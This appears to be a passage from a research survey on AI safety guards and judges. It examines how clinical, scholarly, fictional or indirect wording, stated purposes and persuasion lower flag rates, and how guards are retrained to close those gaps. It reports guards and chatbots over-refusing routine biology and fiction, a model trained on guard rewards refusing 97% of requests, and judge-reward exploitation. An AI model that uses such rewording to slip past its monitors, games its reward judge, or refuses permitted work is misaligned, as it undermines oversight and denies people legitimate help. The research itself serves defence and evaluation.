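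Formal wording has a less consistent effect when it is combined with a credible purpose. The institutional Bengali requests use official prose and name an organisation. Llama Guard 4 flagged them 13 points less often than colloquial requests, but gpt-oss-safeguard flagged them 1 point more often. BanglaSafe has no casual messages from people who claim to work at a university, so it can't show whether the claim would have the same effect without the official prose.

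There is no good evidence that formality alone lowers flagging. In the most direct comparison, between formal and colloquial Bengali, both guards flagged the formal requests more often, even though those requests also had a journalistic purpose that could have made them seem harmless. There is better evidence that claiming an institutional role causes misses, at least for Llama Guard 4, and stronger evidence still that indirect wording does. Scholarly prose is probably harder to flag when it includes one of these, as it often does.

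## Content rules that exempt education, medicine and art

Some of the low flag rates on clinical, scholarly and literary text are probably correct. Most people who write about overdoses in clinical language are nurses, pharmacists or students, and most people who write murder scenes want to entertain readers. If a detector flagged their work as often as it flags blunt requests, nearly all the flags would be mistakes. Content rules often exempt such material for this reason, so a detector that passes a grim case report may be applying its rules correctly.

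This defence covers only what the rules really exempt, so the wording of the exemptions matters.

### What the rules allow

YouTube has one of the most detailed exemptions, covering educational, documentary, scientific and artistic content. YouTube first checks whether a video breaks its rules, and only then whether the video has enough context to stay up. It decides case by case, and adding context does not guarantee an exemption. In December 2025 it extended the exemption to public-interest material such as parliamentary proceedings, according to *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* (Naidu, 2025).

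Other rules apply to chatbots. The assessment standard for AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, sets out which answers annotators should count as violations. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company's models should behave. Researchers write rules too. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave safety judges a definition modelled on those of the large AI companies.

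| Rules | What they exempt | Where the exemption ends |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Rule-breaking videos with educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context | Instructions for self-harm, bombs, firearms or harmful hacking may get no exception |
| AILuminate standard | Information about crimes and self-harm; characters' speech in stories; hateful views in educational material; clinical descriptions of sex; professional advice with a disclaimer | Answers that enable, encourage or endorse the harm, apart from encouragement by a character in a story |
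| Model Spec, February 2025 | Erotica and gore in suitable contexts; transformations of most text that the user supplies | Sexual content involving minors; detailed instructions for a bomb |
| Alloula and colleagues | News, academic work, statistics and victims' resources about self-harm; neutral information about sex, violence and hate | Everything else about self-harm; content meant to arouse; support for hateful ideologies |

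The Model Spec entries come from Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five values, in October 2026, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions firm safety boundaries and a new subsection on considering context carefully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The exemptions have therefore probably survived in substance, although the new version has a new risk taxonomy.

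Few of these exemptions depend on register alone. The exceptions are AILuminate's allowance for clinical descriptions of sex and, more or less, the allowance for academic work on self-harm in the definition by Alloula and colleagues. YouTube's exemption depends more on what the context does for a viewer. Surgery footage is more likely to qualify if the video explains which operation it shows and why, and less likely if the title advertises it as gross. Even nude scenes cut from documentaries are unlikely to qualify if they are overlaid with vulgar captions. For the most harmful subjects, including self-harm and hate speech, the context has to be in the video or audio itself, because viewers may never see the description.

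A text can meet a similar test. When a historian quotes a racist theory to refute it, the refutation is in the text, where a detector can find it. A racist tract written in the same academic tone contains no refutation.

Under AILuminate's rule on professional advice, by contrast, an answer about medicine, law or finance passes if it includes a disclaimer, and annotators don't check whether the advice is true. An answer that gives the wrong dose could pass because it ends by suggesting a doctor, while a correct one would fail without such a suggestion. Meta based Llama Guard 3's categories on the MLCommons taxonomy, which may help explain why that guard flagged so many answers about reproductive health as "specialized advice" in the *RELIANCE* study. Some of those flags may result from the rule rather than from misreading medical language.

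### Usable instructions inside fiction or scholarship

AILuminate's exemption for stories covers encouragement. In a heist scene, one robber may urge another to go through with it, but the chatbot may not urge the user to rob a bank. A separate rule forbids answers that enable crime or self-harm with more than common knowledge, and assembling public facts into a plan counts as more than common knowledge. That rule has no exception for fiction, so a story containing a workable plan presumably breaks it. But the standard doesn't discuss this case, and it tells annotators to lean towards "benign" when an answer is truly ambiguous, so two careful annotators could easily disagree about a long technical thriller.

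The Model Spec's allowance for transformations covers, for example, summarizing a hazardous document that the user has pasted in. The user already has the information, so the summary adds little. A detector that checks only the answer would flag the hazardous material, which would be a false alarm under these rules. To avoid this error, the detector would also need to check the request.

The definition by Alloula and colleagues doesn't treat instructions separately. Read literally, it puts an academic paper that sets out methods of self-harm in the same low-severity group as a table of statistics. The researchers probably didn't intend this, but a judge given only the definition would have no basis for separating the two.

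Apart from that definition, the rules generally still apply to usable instructions in a scholarly or literary setting. They justify flagging accounts, discussions and depictions of harm less often, but not text that would help someone cause it.

In *Know Thy Judge*, the harmful answers that a model retold as stories came from a benchmark that covers disinformation as well as malware. AILuminate's exemption might allow a story in which a character spreads a false rumour, but not the original answer. Some of the register gap for stories could therefore reflect a difference between the guards' rules and the annotators'. A breakdown by type of harm would help show how much.

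### A calibrated detector that misses every harmful clinical request

Another reason to flag some registers less is that harm is less common in them. A detector is calibrated if about 60% of the texts it scores at 60% are harmful, and likewise for other scores. To be calibrated, it must account for how common harm is in each register.

Suppose that 5% of plain requests on some topic are harmful, but only 0.5% of clinical ones. Suppose also that certain warning signs occur in 60% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, in both registers. The signs then have a likelihood ratio of 30, meaning that they are 30 times as common in harmful requests. By Bayes' rule,

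odds of harm after seeing the signs = odds before × likelihood ratio.

For plain requests, this gives odds of 5/95 × 30 ≈ 1.58, or a probability of 61%. For clinical requests, it gives odds of 0.5/99.5 × 30 ≈ 0.15, or 13%. The following results are for 10,000 requests in each register and a threshold of 50%.

| | Plain | Clinical |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 500 | 50 |
| Harmful requests with warning signs | 300 | 30 |
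| Harmless requests with warning signs | 190 | 199 |
| Probability of harm, given the signs | 61% | 13% |
| Requests flagged | 490 | 0 |
| Harmful requests missed | 200 (40%) | 50 (100%) |

The detector is perfectly calibrated and the signs are equally informative in both registers, but it misses every harmful clinical request. The gap between the registers is 60 percentage points.

The base-rate argument applies only while the evidence is ambiguous. A clinical request needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 199 to cross the 50% threshold, and a request with an unmistakable aim would far exceed that. A ratio of 10,000 raises the probability to 98% even for clinical text. Base rates can therefore justify a detector passing an odd question about drug interactions, but not clear instructions for poisoning someone.

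The result also depends on the threshold. A 50% threshold treats a missed harm as no worse than a false alarm. If a false alarm costs c and a miss costs m, the best rule is to flag a text when

probability of harm > c / (c + m).

If a request has a 13% chance of being harmful, flagging it is worthwhile when a miss does more than about 6.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is surely true of help with a biological weapon but may not be true of a crude joke. If the operator lowered the clinical threshold to 10%, the detector would catch 30 of the 50 harmful requests, the same share as in plain wording, and would flag 2% of the harmless ones. But only about one in eight of the flagged clinical requests would be harmful, compared with three in five of the plain ones, and most of the people wrongly stopped would be clinicians and patients.

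### When people choose their register

The base rate of harm in clinical text stays low only if people don't adopt clinical wording to avoid the detector. Suppose that 300 of the 500 people with harmful plain requests start writing like clinicians, and that their requests still show the warning signs. The detector now catches 120 of the 550 harmful requests across both registers, down from 300. It still gives clinical requests with warning signs a 13% chance of being harmful, although 51% of them now are. The operator wouldn't notice unless someone labelled a fresh sample of clinical requests. The outcome could be worse, because Karne's experiments suggest that indirect rewording also weakens the warning signs.

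How much the base rate would change probably depends on the harm. Someone running a fraud has a reason to learn which wording evades detection. A teenager in crisis is much less likely to be thinking about classifiers, so the ordinary base rate may remain fairly accurate for self-harm.

Stated purposes are even easier to change than register, since adding one takes a single sentence and a detector can't check it from the text. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) gives the example of a user who claims to run a shop and asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, and the ideal response answers the question. That seems sensible, because most people who ask this are honest and the methods are common knowledge. But a shoplifter could type the same words, and the case for answering gets weaker as the information gets more dangerous. An operator that wants to rely on a user's profession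 has to verify it some other way, for instance through an agreement with a hospital.

Insincere context is less of a problem for YouTube than for a chatbot, because viewers see the context along with the footage. An explanation of why a stunt is dangerous can discourage viewers even if the uploader added it only to keep the video online. But a chatbot user's claim to be writing a novel does not limit what the user does with the answer.

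The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, got past the safeguards of four leading chatbots in covert tests in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the techniques only as "common", so readers can't tell whether the style of wording or a stated purpose played a part.

### The cost of flagging harmless work

Benchmarks differ in whether they count over-flagging as a failure. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a guardrail violation as either releasing prohibited content or withholding permitted content. AILuminate doesn't score usefulness, as MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* acknowledges, so a system that refused everything could pass.

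The most specific recent figures for biology come from a software company's blog. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* describes a test of six open guards on 40 routine research tasks and 33 tasks with a concealed biological risk. Llama Guard 4 flagged 22 of the routine tasks, Qwen3Guard flagged 14, and WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 11 each. With only 40 routine tasks, the 95% interval for Llama Guard 4's false alarm rate is about 40% to 69%.

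Those false alarms brought little protection. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the risky tasks, but it also flagged more than half of the routine ones. Gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 24% of the risky tasks and 28% of the routine ones, so its verdicts were no better than chance. Shieldstral, a new guard from the French company Mistral, had an AUROC of 0.41, slightly worse than guessing.

All of these tasks were technical, and many came with files of genetic data, so scientific wording doesn't guarantee a low flag rate. Disease names seem to have mattered more. Five of the six guards flagged a study of a meningitis virus and a project on malaria control, and four flagged a diagnostic test for Ebola. Llama Guard 4 cited its indiscriminate weapons category 34 times on routine research and three times on the risky tasks. The guards may have flagged tasks because of alarming words in text they couldn't otherwise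 interpret.

The test is limited because LatchBio wrote both the benchmark and the blog post, and because the guards had to read long stretches of raw sequence data, which made WildGuard repeat itself or output invented sequences instead of a verdict. LatchBio also reports that the commercial services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI tended to refuse routine biology more often than the risky tasks. That result covers whole systems, so it can't be attributed to their detectors. It also predates some changes those companies have made, such as Anthropic's August update for biology queries.

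There are fewer figures on false alarms in medicine. Choi and colleagues measured them mostly on encyclopaedia-style questions, and nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for the questions patients type into current chatbots.

For fiction, the best measurement is still the test of Azure's service in *Rushes*, but many users have also complained. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects reports that Google's Gemini app began blocking ordinary stories after an update in August, and notes that the app's store rating fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars. Annoyed users are the most likely to post, and some may have been annoyed about other things, so the drop in rating can't be converted into a false alarm rate.

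### Do judges follow the written definition?

An exemption works only if the detector applies it. Many operators now include their content rules in a safety judge's instructions and assume the judge will follow them. Alloula and colleagues tested this assumption on 13 judges, ten of them general language models and three built for safety work.

Their main dataset has 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Human annotators recorded which of five categories of harm each prompt mentioned and whether the mention was neutral or severe. With those labels, the team could work out the correct verdict under any definition built from the same categories. They then changed the definition and measured how often each judge changed its verdict:

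steerability = (1/N) · Σ 1[ f(xᵢ | s′) ≠ f(xᵢ | s) ]

Here f(xᵢ | s) is the judge's verdict on prompt xᵢ under the original definition s, s′ is the new definition, and N is the number of prompts. The bracket equals 1 if the verdicts under s and s′ differ and 0 if they agree.

One new definition classified every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another removed the exemption for neutral information, so even a question about where to find help with self-harm counted as unsafe. More than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but the judges changed only about 5% on average, so they made at most a third of the necessary changes. Deleting the definition altogether shifted their accuracy by no more than about two percentage points. The judges had evidently learned a similar definition in training and were mostly applying that one.

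Two further experiments suggest that the difficulty is specific to safety. When the team defined only ball sports as unsafe, most judges classified everything correctly. The exceptions included the two Claude models and Cohere's small Tiny Aya, which misclassified between 15% and 45% of the items that were harmful in the ordinary sense but unrelated to sport. In the other experiment, the team kept the two altered definitions but called the classes "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety, and the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often. They could understand the new rules, but the word "unsafe" seems to have kept them applying the old ones.

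Some resistance to new definitions is useful, because a judge that accepts any definition would also accept a bad one. Alloula and colleagues warn that more adaptable judges are easier to mislead. Instructions can also help, as the shorter grading prompt did in the study by Zhou and colleagues. But that prompt specified what the judge should disregard, which may be easier to follow than a new boundary between safe and unsafe.

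Giving the judges a short explanation raised their average F1 by 0.06 on 194 English prompts that used slang or referred to events after July 2024. Explanations gave no consistent benefit on the multilingual prompts, probably because most judges could already interpret the regional terms. If the same holds for technical vocabulary, defining a financial or medical term would help a guard only when it could not already interpret the term.

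None of the altered definitions made an exception for a particular register, such as allowing something only in fiction. Still, the results suggest that an operator may not be able to close a register gap by rewriting the rules. A judge may keep flagging clinical detail after a medical publisher exempts it, or keep allowing it after a children's service removes the exemption.

A judge can also cite an exemption and misapply it. LatchBio gave gpt-oss-safeguard a rule that allowed general, educational and defensive biology as long as it gave no real help towards a weapon. The model cited the rule in 72% to 82% of trials, but it reasoned its way to a harmless verdict in 84% of the trials on risky tasks, in one case calling the request "educational, legitimate". On the malaria project, it recognised the defensive purpose but still flagged the request, on the grounds that a specific design would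 give too much help.

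## Retraining a guard model on matched wordings

Safety judges made at most a third of the verdict changes that a new written definition called for, so an operator who wants a guard to detect harmful requests more consistently across wordings may have to retrain it. Karne tried this for directness with Qwen3Guard, which had flagged 99% of the blunt requests and 40% of the indirect ones. The experiments varied which wordings appeared in the training examples labelled unsafe and in those labelled safe.

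### What each training set taught the guard

Karne trained on 450 of the 647 requests and kept the other 197 for testing. Each version of the guard was trained for one pass over equal numbers of harmful and harmless rows, in three runs with different random seeds. Karne then reset each version's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chats. The main test measured recall on the 105 held-out requests that Gemma answers when they are worded indirectly. A second test used 24 sets of harmful prompts from other sources, including the five SORRY-Bench sets that use persuasion.

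XSTest has 250 harmless questions that contain an alarming word, such as how to kill a computer process. OR-Bench consists of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Researchers normally use it to measure how often models refuse without good reason, but Karne added 1,350 of its prompts to some of the training sets.

| Training set | Recall, indirect requests | False alarms, indirect harmless chats | False alarms, XSTest | Recall, all 24 outside sets | Recall, persuasion sets |
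|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% | 8% |
| Harmful originals, ordinary chats | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% | 12% |
| Harmful originals, ordinary chats, OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% | 0% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary chats | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% | 58% |
| Harmful and harmless text in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% | 36% |
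| Harmful and harmless text in three wordings, OR-Bench | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% | 4% |
| Harmful and harmless text in three wordings, harm-word questions, distillation | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% | 23% |

Training on the harmful requests in their original wording helped somewhat. Nearly all of these requests were blunt or direct, so the training data had few examples of the wording the guard was missing. The guard's false alarms on XSTest also rose from 1 question to about 34, apparently because it learned to treat alarming words as a sign of harm.

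After being retrained on each harmful request in all three wordings, the guard caught 98% of the indirect requests, including all 88 that Gemma refuses in blunt wording but answers in a softer one. But it also flagged 16% of harmless chats rewritten in indirect wording, compared with 0.7% of the same chats in their original wording. Almost all the indirect text in its training had been harmful, and Karne concludes that the guard treated indirectness itself as the sign of harm. The guard may also have learned to recognise the rewriting, because a language model wrote the indirect versions, both harmful and harmless, while people wrote the ordinary chats.

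Rewriting the harmless chats in the same clinical, academic and fictional wordings addresses both possibilities, because indirect phrasing and the rewriter's habits then occur equally often under each label. After retraining, false alarms on indirect harmless text fell to 1.1%, and recall on indirect harmful requests stayed at 89%.

Llama Guard 3 followed the same pattern, with larger changes. Before retraining, it caught 5% of the indirect harmful requests. Retraining on harmful rewrites alone raised this to 99%, but the model then flagged 38% of the indirect harmless chats. When it was retrained on harmless rewrites as well, it caught 91% of the harmful requests and flagged 1.3% of the harmless chats.

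### The OR-Bench failure

Training a guard on harmless prompts that look harmful, often called hard negatives, can make it miss more harmful requests. To reduce false alarms, Karne added OR-Bench prompts to a training set of the harmful originals and ordinary chats. Recall on the indirect requests fell from 42% to 4%, and the guard caught none of the persuasive requests.

OR-Bench prompts approach alarming subjects indirectly and are all labelled "safe", while the harmful originals were mostly blunt or direct. The guard could separate the two groups by style, without learning what each prompt asked for. Both false alarm rates in the table fell when Karne added the OR-Bench prompts to the harmful originals and ordinary chats, so an operator who monitored only false alarms would have considered the change a success.

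A rough calculation shows why the composition of the training set matters so much. If a guard treats style as a separate piece of evidence, seeing a style should shift its log-odds of harm by

log [ p(style | unsafe) / p(style | safe) ],

where the two probabilities are the shares of unsafe and safe training rows written in that style. Suppose that 5% of ordinary chats and all OR-Bench prompts are indirect. With harmful rewrites and ordinary chats, the ratio is about 33% to 5%, so indirect wording multiplies the odds of harm by nearly seven. With harmless rewrites too, the ratio is 1 and the style carries no information. With harmful originals, ordinary chats and OR-Bench, about 2% of the unsafe rows and 53% of the safe ones are indirect, which divides the odds by about 24.

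Karne concludes that a style becomes a shortcut for the guard when it appears in training under only one label. A style can be quite narrow, though. When Karne added OR-Bench to the training set with both kinds of rewrites, the guard still caught 91% of the indirect requests, but its recall on persuasive ones fell from 36% to 4%. It had apparently learned to tell Karne's indirect phrasing from OR-Bench's and to treat only OR-Bench's as safe. Persuasive requests probably resemble OR-Bench prompts more closely than indirect ones do.

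The source of the harmless text can affect the results. In an earlier version of the experiment, the harmless training prompts came from a different public collection than the chats used to set the threshold. The thresholds rose above 0.99, and the guard trained on the original wordings did worse than the guard that had not been retrained.

### Harmless questions with alarming words

The guard trained on both kinds of rewrites still flagged 9.4% of XSTest, compared with 0.4% before training. Training on the harmful originals raised the rate even more, so the rewrites weren't the cause. Harm words appeared almost entirely in the unsafe rows, so Karne applied the same remedy to vocabulary, taking 450 safe requests that contained such words and rewriting them in all three wordings.

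When these requests were the only harmless training text, the guard gave 7% to 11% of ordinary chats very high scores. This forced the threshold up to 0.9995, which cut recall on the indirect requests to 40%. Using them alongside the ordinary harmless rewrites lowered false alarms on XSTest to 6.8%, with no clear loss of recall.

Karne then added a distillation term, which penalises the new guard for moving its verdict on harmless text away from the untouched guard's. For each harmless row the training loss becomes

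−log p(correct label) + w · KL(new guard ‖ untouched guard),

where KL measures how far apart the two guards' probabilities are and w, the weight of the penalty, was 1. False alarms on XSTest fell to 4.8%. That is about 12 questions, compared with 17 without the penalty and 23 or 24 without the harm-word requests, so the contribution of each step is uncertain.

Recall on persuasive requests was 13 points lower with both additions than with the two kinds of rewrites alone, but still well above the original guard's 8%. Karne leaves each operator to decide how to handle this trade-off.

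The gains on outside prompts also depend on which false alarms are counted. At a 5% false alarm rate on ordinary chats, the original guard flagged 8.0% of XSTest and caught 62% of the outside prompts. The guard with both additions had similar results at a 2% rate (8.6% and 60%). Retraining therefore reduced false alarms on ordinary chats, but at a similar XSTest error rate it did not help the guard catch more outside prompts. The retrained guard still caught far more of the held-out indirect requests (90% against 62%), but these are an easier test of whether the training carries over because they came from the same rewriting process as the training data.

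### Carrying the recipe over to registers

Applying the recipe to registers would mean training the guard on both harmful and harmless requests in every register. Each harmful request would appear in plain, clinical, legal, scholarly and narrative wording, with equal directness and no stated purpose. Harmless requests would appear in the same five versions. They would have to include difficult cases, such as a pharmacist's question about a fatal dose, because the guard could otherwise learn that clinical text about poisons is harmful and other clinical text is safe.

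Retraining on matched wordings is an extension of Karne's results that nobody appears to have tested. Choi and colleagues improved a guard with professional examples, but their harmful and harmless requests also differed in form, and a guard can learn to use that kind of difference as a shortcut.

Labelling would require more care than in Karne's experiment. Softening the wording of a request shouldn't change whether it is harmful, but turning an answer into a story can, so people would have to label each version again. A training set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples also wouldn't reflect how rare harm is in real clinical text, so the operator would have to account for that rarity when setting thresholds.

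The closest test of the idea varied the format of the text. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) presented 1,000 cases, some harmful and some harmless, as requests, answers, longer conversations and logs of AI agents using tools. They trained the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, on these versions, adding a loss that made its internal representations of the same case more similar and those of different cases less similar. Average F1 across three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or rules rose from 24 to 69 out of 100. Training on the same data with ordinary labels alone gave 56, so the matched examples accounted for most of the gain and the extra loss for the rest. Performance on ordinary requests and answers hardly changed. Some of the training logs resembled those in one benchmark, so the result is weaker evidence about formats not used in training.

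High scores after retraining can also be misleading. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on a mixture of safety datasets. The fine-tuned model had an F1 of 91 on new items from the same sources, but 37 on two held-out sources. Harmful items are rare in one of the held-out sources, which alone lowers F1, but accuracy was also lower on the held-out sources, at 81% compared with 89%. A guard retrained on matched wordings should therefore be tested on a register absent from its training data, and on text written by clinicians, lawyers and novelists.

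### Training for consistency without labels

Karne's method needs to know which requests are harmful. The method in *Guarding the Meaning* needs only paraphrases. A language model rewords an answer several times, and the guard scores every version for safety. Training then pulls the scores towards a shared target by minimising

(1/n) · Σ |pᵢ − p̂|,

where pᵢ is the guard's probability that version i is safe, n is the number of versions and p̂ is the target.

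Using the average score as the target made the guards more consistent, partly by making them call nearly everything safe, and accuracy fell. The researchers instead chose the target based on how the scores were distributed. If a few versions score as much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, near the less safe majority. If a few score as much less safe, it is the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly symmetrical, it is the 40th.

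The researchers tested six guards and counted how often at least one paraphrase of an answer reversed the guard's verdict. Averaged over answers the guard had rated confidently safe, confidently unsafe or in between, this rate ranged from 28% to 51% across the guards before retraining and from 7% to 25% afterwards. Accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by one to three points for five guards and fell slightly for the sixth.

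One test used styles absent from training, including legal prose, Shakespearean English and pirate talk. After retraining, all six guards reversed confident "unsafe" verdicts less often, but three reversed confident "safe" verdicts more often. For the larger Granite Guardian, the rate of "safe" reversals rose from 19% to 27%. The results pool all the styles, so the effect of legal prose alone is unknown.

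Consistent verdicts aren't necessarily correct. If a guard misses a harmful answer in most wordings, this training will teach it to miss that answer in the rest too. The method should work better where the guard already catches the harm in most wordings. Qwen3Guard does so for Karne's direct and blunt requests, so training could probably use its scores on those to correct its scores on the indirect ones, without human labels.

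### Guards that reason before judging

Another approach is to have the guard write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. If the guard first reasons about what a request would accomplish, its verdict might depend less on the wording. Among Karne's four guards, gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons first, had the smallest gap between direct and indirect wording, but it is also much larger than the others.

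In *Reflect-Guard*, Lin, You and colleagues (2026) trained Llama Guard 3 on 1,000 examples with short written analyses of each prompt's framing and intent. Recall on disguised harmful prompts rose from 51% to 92%. Most of the gain came from the examples and their labels, since training on these without the analyses raised recall to 85% and gave a slightly better overall F1 (0.86 against 0.84).

The reasoning guard also raised many more false alarms. It flagged 142 of 945 harmless prompts, compared with 34 for the original guard and about 98 for the version trained on labels alone (calculated from its precision and recall). The newly flagged prompts included role-play, fiction and a request to review a controversial academic article. The guard was trained on written analyses that identified framing techniques, and it seems to have learned to treat the framing itself as a sign of harm, even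 when the request was innocent. These false alarms could be worse for novelists and scholars than the original problem.

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same small Llama model with and without reasoning. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. When Na had a reasoning guard generate its reasoning again, the verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs, which suggests that the verdict was usually fixed before the guard generated its reasoning. Na also warns that current benchmarks may not be hard enough to show a benefit from reasoning. That seems likely for indirect requests, since benchmarks contain so few of them.

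Reasoning can make a guard model miss more harmful items when the threshold is strict. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found that a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter guard was more accurate overall with reasoning, but at a 1% false alarm rate it caught only 13.8% of harmful items with reasoning and 40.0% without. Reasoning pushed the guard's scores towards 0 or 1, so its mistakes had scores as extreme as its correct verdicts and no threshold could separate them well. Na reports that, at the same false alarm rate, a reasoning guard caught 10.1% and a small classifier caught 44.8%, though the two also differ in architecture.

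These results concern written reasoning, which *RealGuard* (2026) replaces with internal computation that produces no text. This uses 82 to 167 times fewer reasoning tokens. RealGuard was faster than GuardReasoner, a well-known guard that writes out its reasoning, and scored higher on requests. None of the four studies reports results by register.

### General-purpose models as guards

An operator could also skip the specialised guard and ask a general-purpose model whether a request is harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, popularised this idea. The paper tested several leading models with a one-line instruction to classify a prompt as harmful or benign, and they outperformed specialised products on the market. The comparison was somewhat unfair to some of those products, which were built to spot attacks rather than harmful subjects. Most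 of the tests date from early 2025.

General models have a smaller or less consistent lead in later comparisons. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) reports an average score of 91.4 for GPT-4o as a yes-or-no guard and 79.3 for Llama Guard 4. Pham and colleagues compared newer models with their retrained guard and with guards built for one kind of input.

| Guard | F1, agent logs | F1, rules for agents | F1, user-defined rules |
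|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67 | 82 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62 | 63 | 75 |
| UniGuard (0.6B) | 66 | 65 | 75 |
| AgentDoG (4B), built for agent logs | 71 | 61 | 66 |
| PolicyGuard (4B), built for rule violations | 7 | 88 | 72 |

The specialised guards did best on the inputs they were built for, but PolicyGuard failed almost completely on agent logs. The general models didn't fail this way, which is useful when an operator can't predict what form harmful text will take. Retraining gave a very small guard much of the same stability.

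General-purpose models also differ widely. On 49 harmful prompts with text added to mislead a classifier, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports detection rates from 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 96% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested. Karne didn't test a general-purpose model as a guard, so it's unclear whether one would catch more of the indirect requests than the retrained Qwen3Guard, or flag fewer harmless ones.

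A model may classify a request one way as a guard and treat it another way as a chatbot. In the CeSIA tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was inconsistent on about 30% of prompts, either answering what it had classified as harmful or refusing what it had classified as benign. The rate was above 50% for Mistral Large. A separate call that asks the model to classify each request can therefore catch some requests the same model would answer, but it adds cost and delay to every conversation.

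## Training a chat model against a safety judge

A company can also use a safety judge to train its chat model to give fewer harmful answers. The model changes in response to the judge's scores, so the judge's errors can affect the model's answers. If the judge passes harmful answers written like case notes, training could in principle make such answers more common.

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tracked where harm remained as they trained two small chat models. Their main judge was Jev, the TypeSafe classifier that Mishra and colleagues had tried on reworded requests. Jev is a "decision model", which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. TypeSafe released it in early access in September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*. Saha's *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (2026) lists rivals from Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and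 OpenAI. The low price of decision models suits training. Each run by Lee and colleagues produced 76,800 answers, and in the basic set-up Jev's verdicts cost about $2 per run.

### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, something scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, a common version of this method. At each of 300 steps, the model wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts. About 40% of the prompts were harmful, and the rest were borderline or ordinary.

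For a harmful prompt, the reward was 1 − p, where p is Jev's probability that the answer is harmful. For the other prompts, it was one minus the probability that the answer is a refusal. GRPO then compares each answer with the other seven to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − average of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards.

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

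The penalty for refusing ordinary prompts is needed because a model rewarded only for safe answers can learn to refuse almost everything. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which the only reward was the guard's verdict that an answer was safe. The trained model became almost perfectly safe, but its refusal rate rose from 13% to 97%.

The judge's score is the model's only information about harm. A harmful answer to which Jev assigns a 2% probability of harm gets a reward of 0.98, nearly as much as a harmless one. Training can exploit errors like this if they exist at the start. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) showed this with judges that accepted wrong answers to maths problems.

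### Harmful answers that Jev confidently passes

Jev can serve as the low-compute first stage of a chain of detectors, like the probe that Kramár and colleagues used. Lee and colleagues call the confidence threshold for accepting Jev's verdict the gate, and they set it at 0.93. Confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the probability of harm that Jev gives an answer. A confident miss is a harmful answer to which Jev gives less than a 7% probability of harm, so it never reaches the second judge. Most of the training runs had no second judge, and in those runs the gate only determined which misses counted as confident.

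Before any training, the team ran Jev on answers from WildGuard's test set. According to *WildGuard* (2024), three annotators labelled each answer, and the dataset's creators then inspected the cases where GPT-4 disagreed. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful answers, or 11.2% (the 95% interval is about 8% to 16%), and confidently flagged none of the 1,342 harmless ones. A newer version confidently passed 29 harmful answers and again confidently flagged no harmless ones.

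Other guards missed many of the same answers. Lee and colleagues set Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard to rate 19.4% of answers as unsure, the same share as Jev. Llama Guard 3 then had 29 confident misses, 15 of them among Jev's 30. WildGuard had 33, 16 of them shared with Jev. If the errors were independent, Jev would share about 3 misses (30 × 29/267) with Llama Guard 3 and about 4 with WildGuard. A second guard would therefore catch only about half of Jev's confident misses.

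Some of the shared misses may be errors in the labels, since every good judge will "miss" a harmless answer that was labelled harmful. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, found faulty labels in three benchmarks by checking items where Jev confidently disagreed with the label. On one set of harmful answers, Jev agreed with human labels about as well as the benchmark's own scorer did (kappa 0.809 versus 0.811). Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested judges on essays, chatbot replies and other material unrelated to harm. On Jev's most confident errors, language models gave the same wrong verdict in 96% of their judgements, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the errors were independent. The human raters may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria.

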